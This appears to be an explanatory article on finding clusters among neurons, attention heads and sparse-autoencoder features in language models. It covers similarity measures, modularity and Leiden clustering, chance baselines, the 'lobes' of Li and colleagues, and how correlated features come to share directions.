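# Clustered structure among features and components in large language models

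## The parts of a transformer and how clusters among them are found

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all such models are transformers, which consist of thousands of small components of a few repeated kinds. Researchers who examine trained transformers keep finding groups among these components. Some attention heads work together on one task, some neurons become active on the same passages, and some of the features that researchers extract from a model's activity lie close to one another. Researchers try to establish which groups exist, how much grouping would occur by chance, and whether any group matches a subject of knowledge such as biology, geography or programming. If dangerous knowledge of virology, for example, were stored in its own components, a developer could more easily produce a model without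 it. Most of the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights and at most about ten billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### The components

At each position in the text, a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 entries. Every component adds a vector to the stream, so Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream that enters any layer as the sum of an embedding for the token, an embedding for its position, and the outputs of all earlier components. Components can affect those in later layers only through this stream.

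Attention heads and neurons are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a weight for each position, takes the weighted average of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. A neuron is one hidden unit in the feedforward (MLP) part of a layer, and it works on a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream x with a fixed direction r, applies a nonlinear function g to the result, and adds g(r·x) times a second fixed direction w to the stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. Researchers say that a component "reads" along r when it takes the product with r, and "writes" along w when it adds a multiple of w to the stream.

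Many neurons respond to more than one kind of input, which complicates grouping them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) addresses the leading suspected cause, superposition. In superposition, a model stores more features (true properties of the data, such as a text being in French) than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap does little harm to the model as long as few features are present at once, but it makes single neurons hard to interpret. Each neuron's direction overlaps slightly with many features and its activity mixes them, so a researcher who groups neurons may be grouping mixtures of features.

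A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network, which researchers train after the language model and separately from it, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, an activation vector x gives

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each row of M is one dictionary direction, and c holds the strength of each. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises spreading it over many directions, and α sets the balance. For Pythia-70M, an open model of 70 million parameters with a 512-entry stream, a dictionary twice as wide as the stream has 1,024 entries. From here on, "feature" means one entry of an SAE's dictionary, with a direction in activation space and a strength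 on each token.

Some features are easy to interpret, and others are less so. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active only on apostrophes, and switching it off mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token. They also had GPT-4 write a description of each feature, then measured how well a language model could use that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. For the first five features of one dictionary, the correlations between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, and the feature labelled as legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. The quality of such labels matters because they are often the evidence for what a cluster of features is about.

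The method also assumes that the model computes features, that each feature is a single direction, that features combine by addition, and that few are active at a time (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Concepts*). Where these assumptions fail, the dictionary entries may not be the units the model uses. The choice of axes can matter even without a dictionary. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) investigates how rotating a network's representation can bring out modular structure that the individual neurons do not show.

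### Measuring similarity

The procedure is much the same for all kinds of items. A researcher chooses the items and a measure of similarity between pairs, puts the similarities into a matrix or graph, and divides it into groups with an algorithm. The researcher then compares the result with a null model, a randomised comparison that shows how much clustering would appear by chance. A cluster is any group of items that are more similar, or more closely linked, to each other than to the rest.

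Studies differ most in the measure of similarity. The simplest measure compares direction, using the cosine of the angle between two features' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Another is co-activation, meaning that two components are active on the same token, passage or prompt more often than chance predicts. The length of text over which co-activation is counted matters, because two features may never be active on the same token but still be active in most of the same documents. Li and colleagues count two features as occurring together if both are active within the same 256 tokens.

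The connection between two components can be measured from the model's weights alone, without running it on text. Wang takes the matrix W through which one component writes and the matrix R through which a later one reads, and computes C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖), where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine between the first one's writing direction and the second one's reading direction. Under a random rotation of either component, C² averages exactly 1/d in a stream of d dimensions, which gives a chance level for comparison.

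Researchers can also compare components by their effects on the model's output. They ablate a component, meaning they switch it off, usually by setting its activity to zero. They often measure the effect with KL divergence, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities move (0 means no change). Two components are alike in this sense if ablating them changes the same predictions.

A cluster under one of these measures is not necessarily a cluster under another, but the measures are related. Among the neuron pairs that Wang counts as wired together, with a cosine of at least 0.5, the median absolute correlation of activity on ordinary text is 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

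To turn similarities into a graph, the researcher must also choose whether to link every pair above a threshold, link each item to its k nearest neighbours, or link all pairs and weight the links. The choice is easy to overlook in a methods section, and von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, knew of no theoretical results on how it affects the resulting clusters.

### Dividing the graph

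Spectral clustering, which von Luxburg sets out step by step, replaces each node with a short list of coordinates in which the groups are easy to see:

1. Build the weight matrix W of the graph and the diagonal matrix D that holds each node's total link weight.
2. Form the Laplacian L = D − W and compute the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give node i the i-th entry of each of these eigenvectors as its coordinates.
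4. Run k-means on the coordinates. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves the centres to the middle of their points, and repeats.

The method works because, for any assignment f of numbers to nodes, fᵀLf equals half the sum of w(fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of nodes, where w is the weight of their link. This sum is small when strongly linked nodes have similar numbers. For two triangles joined by a single link, the first eigenvector is constant. The second, up to scale, has the entries 1, 1 and 0.56 on one triangle and −0.56, −1 and −1 on the other, with 0.56 and −0.56 at the joined corners, so the sign of each entry shows which triangle the node belongs to. However, the user has to supply k, and the algorithm returns k groups whether or not the data contain them.

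A second family of methods looks for the division with the highest modularity, a score that Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced. It measures how many links fall inside the groups beyond what random linking with the same number of links per node would give. In the notation of McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, slightly simplified,

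Q = Σ [ e/m − (K/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the number of links in the graph, e the number inside the group, and K the sum of the group's link counts, node by node. Groups that an algorithm finds in a graph in this way are called communities.

The two triangles have 7 links in all. Each triangle has 3 links inside it, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 links, so K is 7. The division into triangles therefore scores 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes into one group scores 1 − 1 = 0, and leaving each node on its own scores about −0.17.

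No practical algorithm can check every division of a large graph, so researchers use shortcuts. The best known is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues presented in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008) and used to find language communities among 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone network. Every node starts in its own community. The algorithm goes through the nodes one at a time and moves each to the neighbouring community that raises Q most, or leaves it in place if no move raises Q. Once no node moves, the algorithm merges each community into a single node, adds up the links between communities, and starts again on the smaller graph. It stops when Q no longer rises.

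Louvain can produce communities that are internally disconnected, a defect that went largely unnoticed for a decade. This can happen when a node that holds a community together moves out, leaving parts that stay in the same community although no link joins them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found up to 25% of communities badly connected and up to 16% disconnected in their experiments. Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step between moving and merging. This step separates each community into single nodes and regroups those that are well connected to it, so that the community can split before merging fixes its membership. They prove that the resulting communities are always connected.

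Both algorithms have a resolution setting, γ, which controls whether they return few large groups or many small ones. It multiplies the second term in Q and is normally 1. For the two triangles, a single group of six is the best answer when γ is below about 0.29, and the triangles themselves begin to break up when γ is above about 2.3.

The problem remains when γ is left at 1. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that maximising Q can miss small groups, however clear they are, because the smallest group it can detect depends on the size of the whole network. Suppose the rest of the network has no link to the two triangles. The algebra in McDiarmid and Skerman implies that once the whole network has 25 links, the highest Q puts both triangles into one community, even though the triangles are unchanged. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007)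 gives a similar case in a connected network, where modularity merges tight groups once their number exceeds the square root of the number of links. A count of communities in a model therefore means little unless one also knows the resolution and the size of the graph. McDiarmid and Skerman also show that deleting a small share of the links can shift Q by at most about twice that share, but may change the best division a good deal.

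### Comparing with chance

A positive Q does not show that a graph has real communities. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of being linked, which gives about 400 links. A random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. But 200 nodes can be divided in so many ways that one division will typically have about 36 links inside every group by chance. That division has a Q of about 0.49, higher than that of the two triangles. For large random graphs in which every node has exactly three links, McDiarmid and Skerman report a modularity of at least 0.667.

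The chance level falls as the graph gets denser. McDiarmid and Skerman give an upper limit for it of 3.06 divided by the square root of the average number of links per node, or about 0.31 for 100 links and 0.10 for 1,000. A Q of 0.3 might therefore be no evidence of clustering in a sparse graph but strong evidence in a dense one.

A fair null model randomises the graph (or the weights or activations behind it), runs the same algorithm on the result, and compares the best scores. Comparing the algorithm's groups with random groups on the original graph is too weak a test. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that random groups have an expected Q below zero on every graph, so almost any optimised division will score higher. The result also depends heavily on what the randomisation preserves. In GPT-2 small, Wang finds that 47% of head pairs, averaged over three types of connection, lie well above the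 level that random rotation predicts. This is because trained weights are far from random, and a graph with nearly half of all possible links would be of little use for finding groups. Wang therefore compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, which leaves 1,051 links out of 28,512 candidates. Louvain divides the resulting graph into five communities, and the division is stable across ten runs.

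Studies often have two groupings of the same items, for instance one by direction and one by co-activation, and need to know how far they agree. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) starts from pairs of items and counts how often the two groupings treat a pair alike, together in both or apart in both. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) starts from how much the group label in one grouping tells about the label in the other. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, is the usual reference for it. Both scores make the same correction:

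(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

On both the ARI and the AMI, chance agreement scores about 0 and identical groupings score 1. The correction for chance can be large. If the corners of the two triangles are numbered 1 to 6, the groupings {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, but the ARI is only 0.24 and the AMI about 0.30.

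### What a two-dimensional picture can show

Many papers on SAE features include a scatter plot in which related features form coloured islands. These plots are usually made with t-SNE or UMAP, which place high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. t-SNE can make clusters look much more separate than they are. It turns each squared distance into a closeness score, exp(−distance²/2σ²), and divides by the sum of the scores from that point. Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and the sum by the same factor, so the map doesn't change. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that for any clustered data set there is another with the same t-SNE maps but arbitrarily weak separation between clusters. In a test with 200 points almost equally far apart, they obtained strikingly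 different maps by changing the squared distances by at most 1%.

A large SAE dictionary may well be the sort of data on which t-SNE is least stable, because features whose directions are nearly perpendicular are nearly the same distance apart. The islands in a t-SNE plot do reflect some structure, since the weakly separated data in the proof keep the same order of near and far neighbours as the original, but the plot doesn't show how strong the separation is. Earlier work that Bergam and colleagues cite proves that t-SNE displays clusters when they are round and far apart in the data, but seeing clusters in a plot doesn't establish that the data contain such clusters. The evidence on UMAP is empirical. They cite a 2023 study of single-cell genetic data, by Chari and Pachter, which found that both methods often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. A plot of this kind is a reasonable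 way to look for groups, but the evidence for them has to come from the original distances.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers and commentary on this subject often move from one claim to a stronger one without new evidence. The weakest claim is that components cluster, and a comparison with a good null model is enough to support it.

A stronger claim is that a cluster does one job. Similarity alone cannot establish this, because components may be active together but contribute to different things. Testing the claim requires ablating the cluster, which should damage the job much more than other abilities, and do more harm than ablating a random set of the same size from the same layers. Wang tests one of the five communities in GPT-2 small this way. Its 30 heads include all five induction heads, which let a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. Fixing the outputs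 of all 30 at their average removed 94.7% of the model's gain from repetition, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random sets. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. This is good evidence that the community is necessary for copying, but weaker evidence that copying is all it does, because the community also contains two of the three "name-mover" heads. These belong to a circuit of about two dozen heads for a different task, working out which name should come next in a sentence.

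The strongest claim about a cluster is that it holds one separable domain. A domain is a subject of world knowledge, such as medicine or programming, and it is separable if one can remove or change its components while other domains keep working. A cluster can do a single job without holding a separable domain. For example, copying a repeated sequence is as useful in a medical article as in a computer program, so a cluster devoted to copying would serve many subjects.

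Earlier work on small networks drew the same distinctions. Starting with *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a group at Berkeley and elsewhere applied spectral clustering to the weights of image classifiers. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large networks trained on ImageNet photographs divided more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, though many smaller ones did so only under particular training methods. This supports the first claim. To study what the clusters did, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared each one with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clusters were important for accuracy more often than chance would predict, though not always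 more important on average. Neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to the same image features, but not to the same class of object, which is an image classifier's closest equivalent to a subject of knowledge.

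## Regions of related features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

Features with related meanings tend to lie close together in an SAE's dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic noticed this in 2023, when they trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same one-layer transformer. The smallest dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The middle one had three: one fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text. The largest had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting. When they plotted all three dictionaries together using UMAP, the base64 features formed one tight group and the features for Arabic script formed another.

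According to Li and colleagues, some of the earlier theory that motivated SAEs implied that a network would spread its features as far apart as possible, in nearly perpendicular directions. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so even modest similarities between related features stand out.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a blog post about the work, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, its neighbours concern San Francisco and California, and a feature for inner conflict also lies near features for related ideas. The dictionary of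 1 million features has a broader feature for tourist attractions, which responds to the bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

These examples make it plausible that closeness in the dictionary reflects meaning, but they don't measure how often it does. Features could also have related neighbours without forming clusters, if they change gradually in meaning with no boundaries between groups. And much of a very large dictionary may have no observable meaning, since about 65% of the 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

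### Finding features that fire in the same documents

*The Geometry of Concepts* (preprint October 2024, published in *Entropy* in March 2025) tries to quantify the relation. Li and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2b, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They used an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12, near the middle of the model, from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. On average, 41 of these features are active on each token.

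They first measured which features fire in the same stretches of text. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources, through the model. They used at most 1,024 tokens from each document, in blocks of 256, which gives at most 200,000 blocks. A feature counted as present in a block if its strength went above 1 anywhere in it. For every pair of features (about 134 million), they counted the blocks in which both were present, converted the counts into similarity scores, and ran spectral clustering on the scores with a chosen number of groups. They call the groups lobes, after the lobes of a brain. The procedure doesn't use the features' directions, so one can test afterwards whether a lobe also occupies its own region of space.

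The conversion from counts to similarity matters more than it may seem, because features differ greatly in how often they fire. Let a be the number of blocks in which both features fire, b and c the numbers in which only the first or only the second does, and d the number in which neither does. Li and colleagues compared five measures:

- simple matching: (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)
- Jaccard: a / (a + b + c)
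- Dice: 2a / (2a + b + c)
- overlap: a divided by the number of blocks in which the rarer feature fires
- phi: (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and both fire in 60 of the same blocks. Then a is 60, b and c are 40, and d is 860, so phi is (51,600 − 1,600) / 90,000, or about 0.56. If the features were unrelated, they would fire together in about 10 blocks. With a at 10, b and c at 90, and d at 810, phi is exactly 0. Simple matching gives this unrelated pair a score of 0.82, because both features are absent from most blocks.

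The table gives all five scores for these two pairs and three others, again with 1,000 blocks.

| Pair of features | Simple matching | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blocks each, 60 shared | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 100 blocks each, 10 shared (unrelated) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 blocks each, none shared | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 100 and 900 blocks, 90 shared (unrelated) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 |
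| 20 and 200 blocks, 20 shared | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Simple matching gives its highest score to two rare features that never fire together, so clustering with it will tend to group features by rarity. The overlap coefficient gives misleadingly high scores to pairs that include a very common feature, because such a feature overlaps with nearly everything. Jaccard and Dice each give the same score, to two decimals, to the unrelated pair in the fourth row and the pair in the last row, even though the rarer feature in the last row never fires without the other. Phi is the only one of the five measures that is always 0 for unrelated features.

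Phi has its own drawback, though, because it favours links between features of similar frequency. It can reach 1 only if two features fire in exactly the same blocks, and the pair in the last row could not score above 0.29 however closely their meanings were related. A narrow feature, such as one for a single programming command, will therefore look only weakly linked to a broad feature that always accompanies it, such as one for source code in general.

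### What the lobes respond to

With two groups, spectral clustering on the phi scores split the dictionary into lobes of roughly equal size. One lobe was more active on source code and mathematics, the other on English prose. With three groups, the code and mathematics lobe stayed mostly intact and the English lobe split in two. One part was more active on short text and dialogue, such as chat messages and parliamentary proceedings, and the other on scientific papers. All five similarity measures produced a code and mathematics lobe, but they disagreed about the rest.

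Li and colleagues based these labels on a further run of 10,000 documents. For each block of 256 tokens, they noted which lobe had the largest share of its features firing. The Pile includes the source of every document, so they could count how often each lobe ranked first on each type of text. This is a better basis for a label than reading through a few features, because it covers every feature in the lobe. However, the counts ignore how far ahead the top lobe was. A lobe with 11% of its features firing ranks first whether the next lobe has 10.9% or 2%, so the counts show which lobe ranks first most often on code but not whether the other lobes have few features firing there.

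The researchers also chose the number of lobes, and nothing in the results shows that either two or three is the right number. The boundary between code and mathematics on one side and prose on the other remains when the number changes from two to three, so it is the best supported of the divisions.

At this coarse scale, that boundary looks more like a division between kinds of text than between subjects such as biology and geography. Code and mathematics share brackets, symbols and short variable names, and differ from prose on almost every line. Chat and scientific papers differ in style as well as in content. A paper on virology and one on astronomy would presumably both activate features mainly in the scientific lobe. The document labels in The Pile mostly record where a text came from, so finer divisions would have been hard to detect with them.

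### Whether the lobes occupy separate regions

Li and colleagues then tested whether features in the same lobe also lie close together in space. The features appear to do so on a t-SNE map, but such maps exaggerate separation, so the two numerical tests are stronger evidence.

For the first test, the researchers clustered the features again, using only the cosines between their directions, and measured how well this grouping agreed with the lobes using the AMI, which is 0 for chance agreement. They then shuffled the labels of the second grouping many times to see what scores chance would produce. For the second test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a feature's coordinates, to predict the feature's lobe from its direction. They fitted it on 80% of the features and tested it on the remaining 20%, using balanced accuracy. This is the average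 of the success rates for each lobe, so always guessing the larger lobe does no better than chance. For comparison, they replaced the real directions with random ones.

Phi gave the closest match between lobes and positions in both tests. Its AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled scores, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy on random directions. Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke", and these results surely rule out pure chance.

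However, neither number measures how well the lobes match the geometry. A distance in standard deviations is the size of an effect divided by how much it varies by chance, which is very little with thousands of features. The underlying scores appear only in charts. The labelled AMI scale ends at 0.06 in the chart for the 954 standard deviations, and the accuracy scale runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the chart for the classifier.

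A short calculation supports reading the first score as about 0.06. Li and colleagues don't give the number of lobes in this test, but an accuracy scale that starts at 0.5 points to two, since 0.5 is what guessing achieves with two lobes. If both groupings split 16,384 features into equal halves, shuffling makes the AMI vary around 0 with a standard deviation of

√2 / (2 × 16,384 × ln 2) ≈ 0.00006

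and 954 times this (before rounding) is 0.059. For two equal splits, an AMI of that size means that the groupings agree on about 64% of the features, where chance would give 50%. The number of standard deviations also grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The same 64% agreement would be about 58 standard deviations with 1,000 features and about 61,000 with the million-feature dictionary from Claude 3 Sonnet.

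The classifier did considerably better, placing about four features in five correctly if its accuracy was close to 0.8. This makes sense because the classifier is given the lobes and finds the direction that best separates them. Clustering by cosine doesn't use the lobes, and divides the dictionary wherever the directions differ most, which may reflect some other property. The results suggest that the lobes do lean towards different parts of the space, but that the division between them is not the most prominent one there. The lobes also overlap, so they can be called regions only if regions may blur into one another. For two bell-shaped clouds of equal width, an accuracy of 0.8 means that the centres are about 1.7 standard deviations apart along the best direction, which is too close to leave a gap.

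The match remains weak with smaller groups. Li and colleagues also plotted the AMI for up to about 1,000 clusters, on a chart whose labelled scale ends at 0.2. In their summary, they write that co-occurring features cluster in space "at coarse enough scale".

The comparisons with chance are also fairly lenient. Shuffling the labels destroys every relation between lobe and position, so even an uninteresting relation will produce an impressive result. Firing frequency could create such a relation. Phi favours links between features that fire about equally often, and an appendix to the paper suggests that position depends on frequency too: in another layer-12 dictionary for the same model, the rarest third of the features lie more along the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Common and rare features could therefore end up in different lobes and different places even if their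 meanings played no role. Shuffling labels only among features of similar frequency would test for this. Frequency probably can't explain the whole result, since the lobes respond so differently to code and prose, but it could account for part of the match.

Li and colleagues also compared individual features without using a clustering algorithm, and the results agreed with their main tests. For each feature, they found the features with the most similar directions and computed phi for those pairs. Phi was higher than for randomly drawn pairs, and it rose as the directions became more similar. The pattern was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0. This is probably the most direct support for the neighbourhoods that Anthropic described, because it covers the whole dictionary and uses the original angles.

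None of these tests determines whether the geometry comes from the model, its training text or the way SAEs learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the structure forms.

### Parallelograms and the shape of the whole dictionary

*The Geometry of Concepts* describes structure at three scales, and the lobes are at the middle one. At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms, which they call crystals. The best-known example comes from older word-embedding models, where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen". If features were arranged this way, clustering the differences between all pairs of features would produce a cluster for each relation, such as the one between a country and its capital.

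The first search through the dictionary found mostly noise. To see why, Li and colleagues turned from features to the model's activations on single words, using word pairs with known relations. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, for instance, should form a trapezoid with two parallel sides, but they did not, mainly because of word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, and the activations had a strong direction for length. The researchers removed such irrelevant directions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known groups relative to the spread within each group. The differences between paired words then formed much tighter clusters.

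This is weaker evidence about dictionaries than the term "crystals" suggests. The clear examples come from activations on words, and someone must specify in advance which pairs belong together, so some tightening is bound to happen on the pairs the method was fitted to. The preprint concluded that parallelograms "get revealed" once the distracting directions are removed, and the journal version changed this to "may be revealed". It also adds that some of these directions had no clear linguistic meaning, which would make them harder to remove from a dictionary when nobody knows the relations beforehand.

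At the largest scale, the dictionary's features form a cloud of points that is wider in some directions than in others. Li and colleagues computed the cloud's variance along each of its principal axes (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix) and found that the variances fall off roughly as a power of their rank. At layer 12 the power is −0.47, so the variance along the first axis is nearly nine times that along the hundredth. At layers 0 and 24 the powers are −0.24 and −0.25, and the ratio is only about three. A round Gaussian cloud has a much flatter profile. The variances of the model's raw activations also fall off less steeply than those of the features, which is odd if the dictionary merely mirrors the activations. Li and colleagues leave the reason open.

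An elongated cloud need not contain clusters, however. A single Gaussian cloud stretched like a cigar can have exactly these variances and no groups at all. The authors therefore defined a separate measure, clustering entropy:

clustering entropy = H(Gaussian) − H(features)

H stands for entropy, which is higher when points are more widely spread. The first term is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance as the features, which is the highest entropy possible for that covariance. The second term estimates the entropy of the actual features from the distance between each one and a near neighbour. A higher clustering entropy therefore means more clustering. For example, a one-dimensional Gaussian scores 0, while points in two clumps at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, score about 1.6.

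The description of the results contradicts this definition. The text describes the features as strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, which should mean that clustering entropy is high there. But the chart's caption describes it as reduced in middle layers, and the journal version repeats this in the text and presents the two statements as consistent. The chart may instead show the plain entropy of the features, which would be lower when they are more concentrated. There is also an error in the printed formula for the Gaussian term, which adds the full sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, while the standard formula adds half of it. If the code contains the same error, the baseline would shift between layers whenever the eigenvalues do, which could produce a trend even if clustering did not change. Until someone recomputes the figure from the public code, the claim that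 middle layers are more clustered is not reliable enough to build on.

### Other models and dictionaries

The analyses at the three scales use different layers, but all the published lobe tests use one dictionary, at one layer of one fairly small model. The same Gemma Scope collection has dictionaries for the other layers and for Gemma-2-9b, a model about four times as large, so repeating the tests would take little new training. It would be especially useful to know whether the code and mathematics lobe persists in a larger dictionary, because larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, and phi gives lower scores to links between narrow and broad features.

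In a related project from the summer of 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-occurrence in dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. They found that most features fire independently, and that only a small fraction form clusters whose members fire together more than chance predicts, especially in small dictionaries. A lobe partition, by contrast, puts every feature in some lobe, however weakly it co-occurs with the others there. Part of the difference may come from the length of text over which co-occurrence is measured. Over a block of 256 tokens, almost any feature that is more common in code than in prose will be correlated with other such features. If so, a lobe is a loose collection of features that fire in the same kind of document, while the tightly linked groups are far smaller and leave out most of the dictionary.

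## Why features that occur together end up close together

Related features lie close together, although the theory behind SAEs implies that a network should spread them apart. Work from 2026 attributes much of this closeness to the training text. Features that often occur together can share directions with little downside, and the overlap can even help a network recover them. Most of the evidence comes from networks much smaller and simpler than a language model.

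### The case for spreading features apart

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data. Each network receives a list f of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter vector h = Wf, and is trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i, and b holds a learned bias for each feature. In the main experiments, the features are active independently of one another, and usually only a small fraction of the time.

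Suppose only feature i is active, with strength 1. Every other output should be zero, but output j receives wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ before the ReLU. If the two directions overlap, feature i can produce a false reading of feature j, which researchers call interference. The ReLU removes negative readings, so only positive overlap does harm, and the best directions point away from one another. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, their networks stored many features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Others formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons or square antiprisms, with separate groups in perpendicular subspaces. The researchers warned that such regular shapes might be partly a product of the toy model.

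*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested pairs of features that always fire together and found that partners ended up close together only when the network had too few dimensions to keep them apart. With two pairs in two dimensions, training placed partners at right angles. With three pairs, it placed them side by side. When the features fired on more inputs, partners merged into a single direction.

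In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued that this theory leaves out important information about how features are arranged. Suppose a model's activations are described only by listing the features and when each one fires, with any set of nearly perpendicular directions allowed. Mendel argued that a copy built from this description would lose information that the model can use. For example, Engels and colleagues had found that the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, which the description leaves out. Mendel also cited feature splitting and the rich structure in UMAP plots, though the plots are weaker evidence because they can mislead.

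Mendel thought explaining the gap might require a separate explanation of each shape, an addition to superposition, or a new theory to replace superposition, and gave the last option a substantial probability. On this view, adding a list of correlations between features to the description would not be enough. Later work suggests that correlations explain more than Mendel expected, including the circles.

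### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, keep the network of Elhage and colleagues but train it on correlated data. They write the recovered strength of feature i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The term ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the features fire independently, the interference is noise. But if the features that overlap with i tend to fire when i does, the interference arrives when f̂ᵢ should be high, and adds to the signal.

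The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the two always occur together. If each has a weight of 1/√2 and the biases are zero, then when both features are active, each output receives ½ from its own feature and ½ from the other, so both are recovered exactly. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas they would add up to 2 if each feature had a weight of length 1 so that its output didn't need the other's contribution. The smaller total matters because developers usually train language models with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

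The arrangement fails when only one feature fires. Both outputs are then ½, which shows that one of the two fired but not which one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the opposite arrangement, with weights of 1 and −1, which succeeds when only one feature fires and fails when both do.

| | Same direction (1/√2 and 1/√2) | Opposite directions (1 and −1) |
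|---|---|---|
| Outputs when both fire | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Squared error when both fire | 0 | 2 |
| Outputs when only the first fires | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Squared error when only one fires | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 2 |

Which of the two arrangements has the lower average error depends on how often the features fire together. If each feature fires on a share p of inputs and both fire on a share q, the average error is p − q for the shared direction and 2q for opposite directions. Sharing is therefore better when q is more than a third of p, meaning that each feature is present more than a third of the time that the other fires. If two features are independent and each fires on 5% of inputs, each is present only 5% of the time that the other fires, so opposite directions are better.

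The same reduction in squared weights is possible with more features. If d features vary in only m independent patterns, a network can recover all of them from m dimensions by projecting the data onto its principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The squared weights then add up to m, compared with about d for an arrangement that relies on the ReLU to remove interference. Real text has more than m patterns for any practical m, but a few of them account for much of the variation, so the projection leaves only a moderate error, some of which the ReLU can remove.

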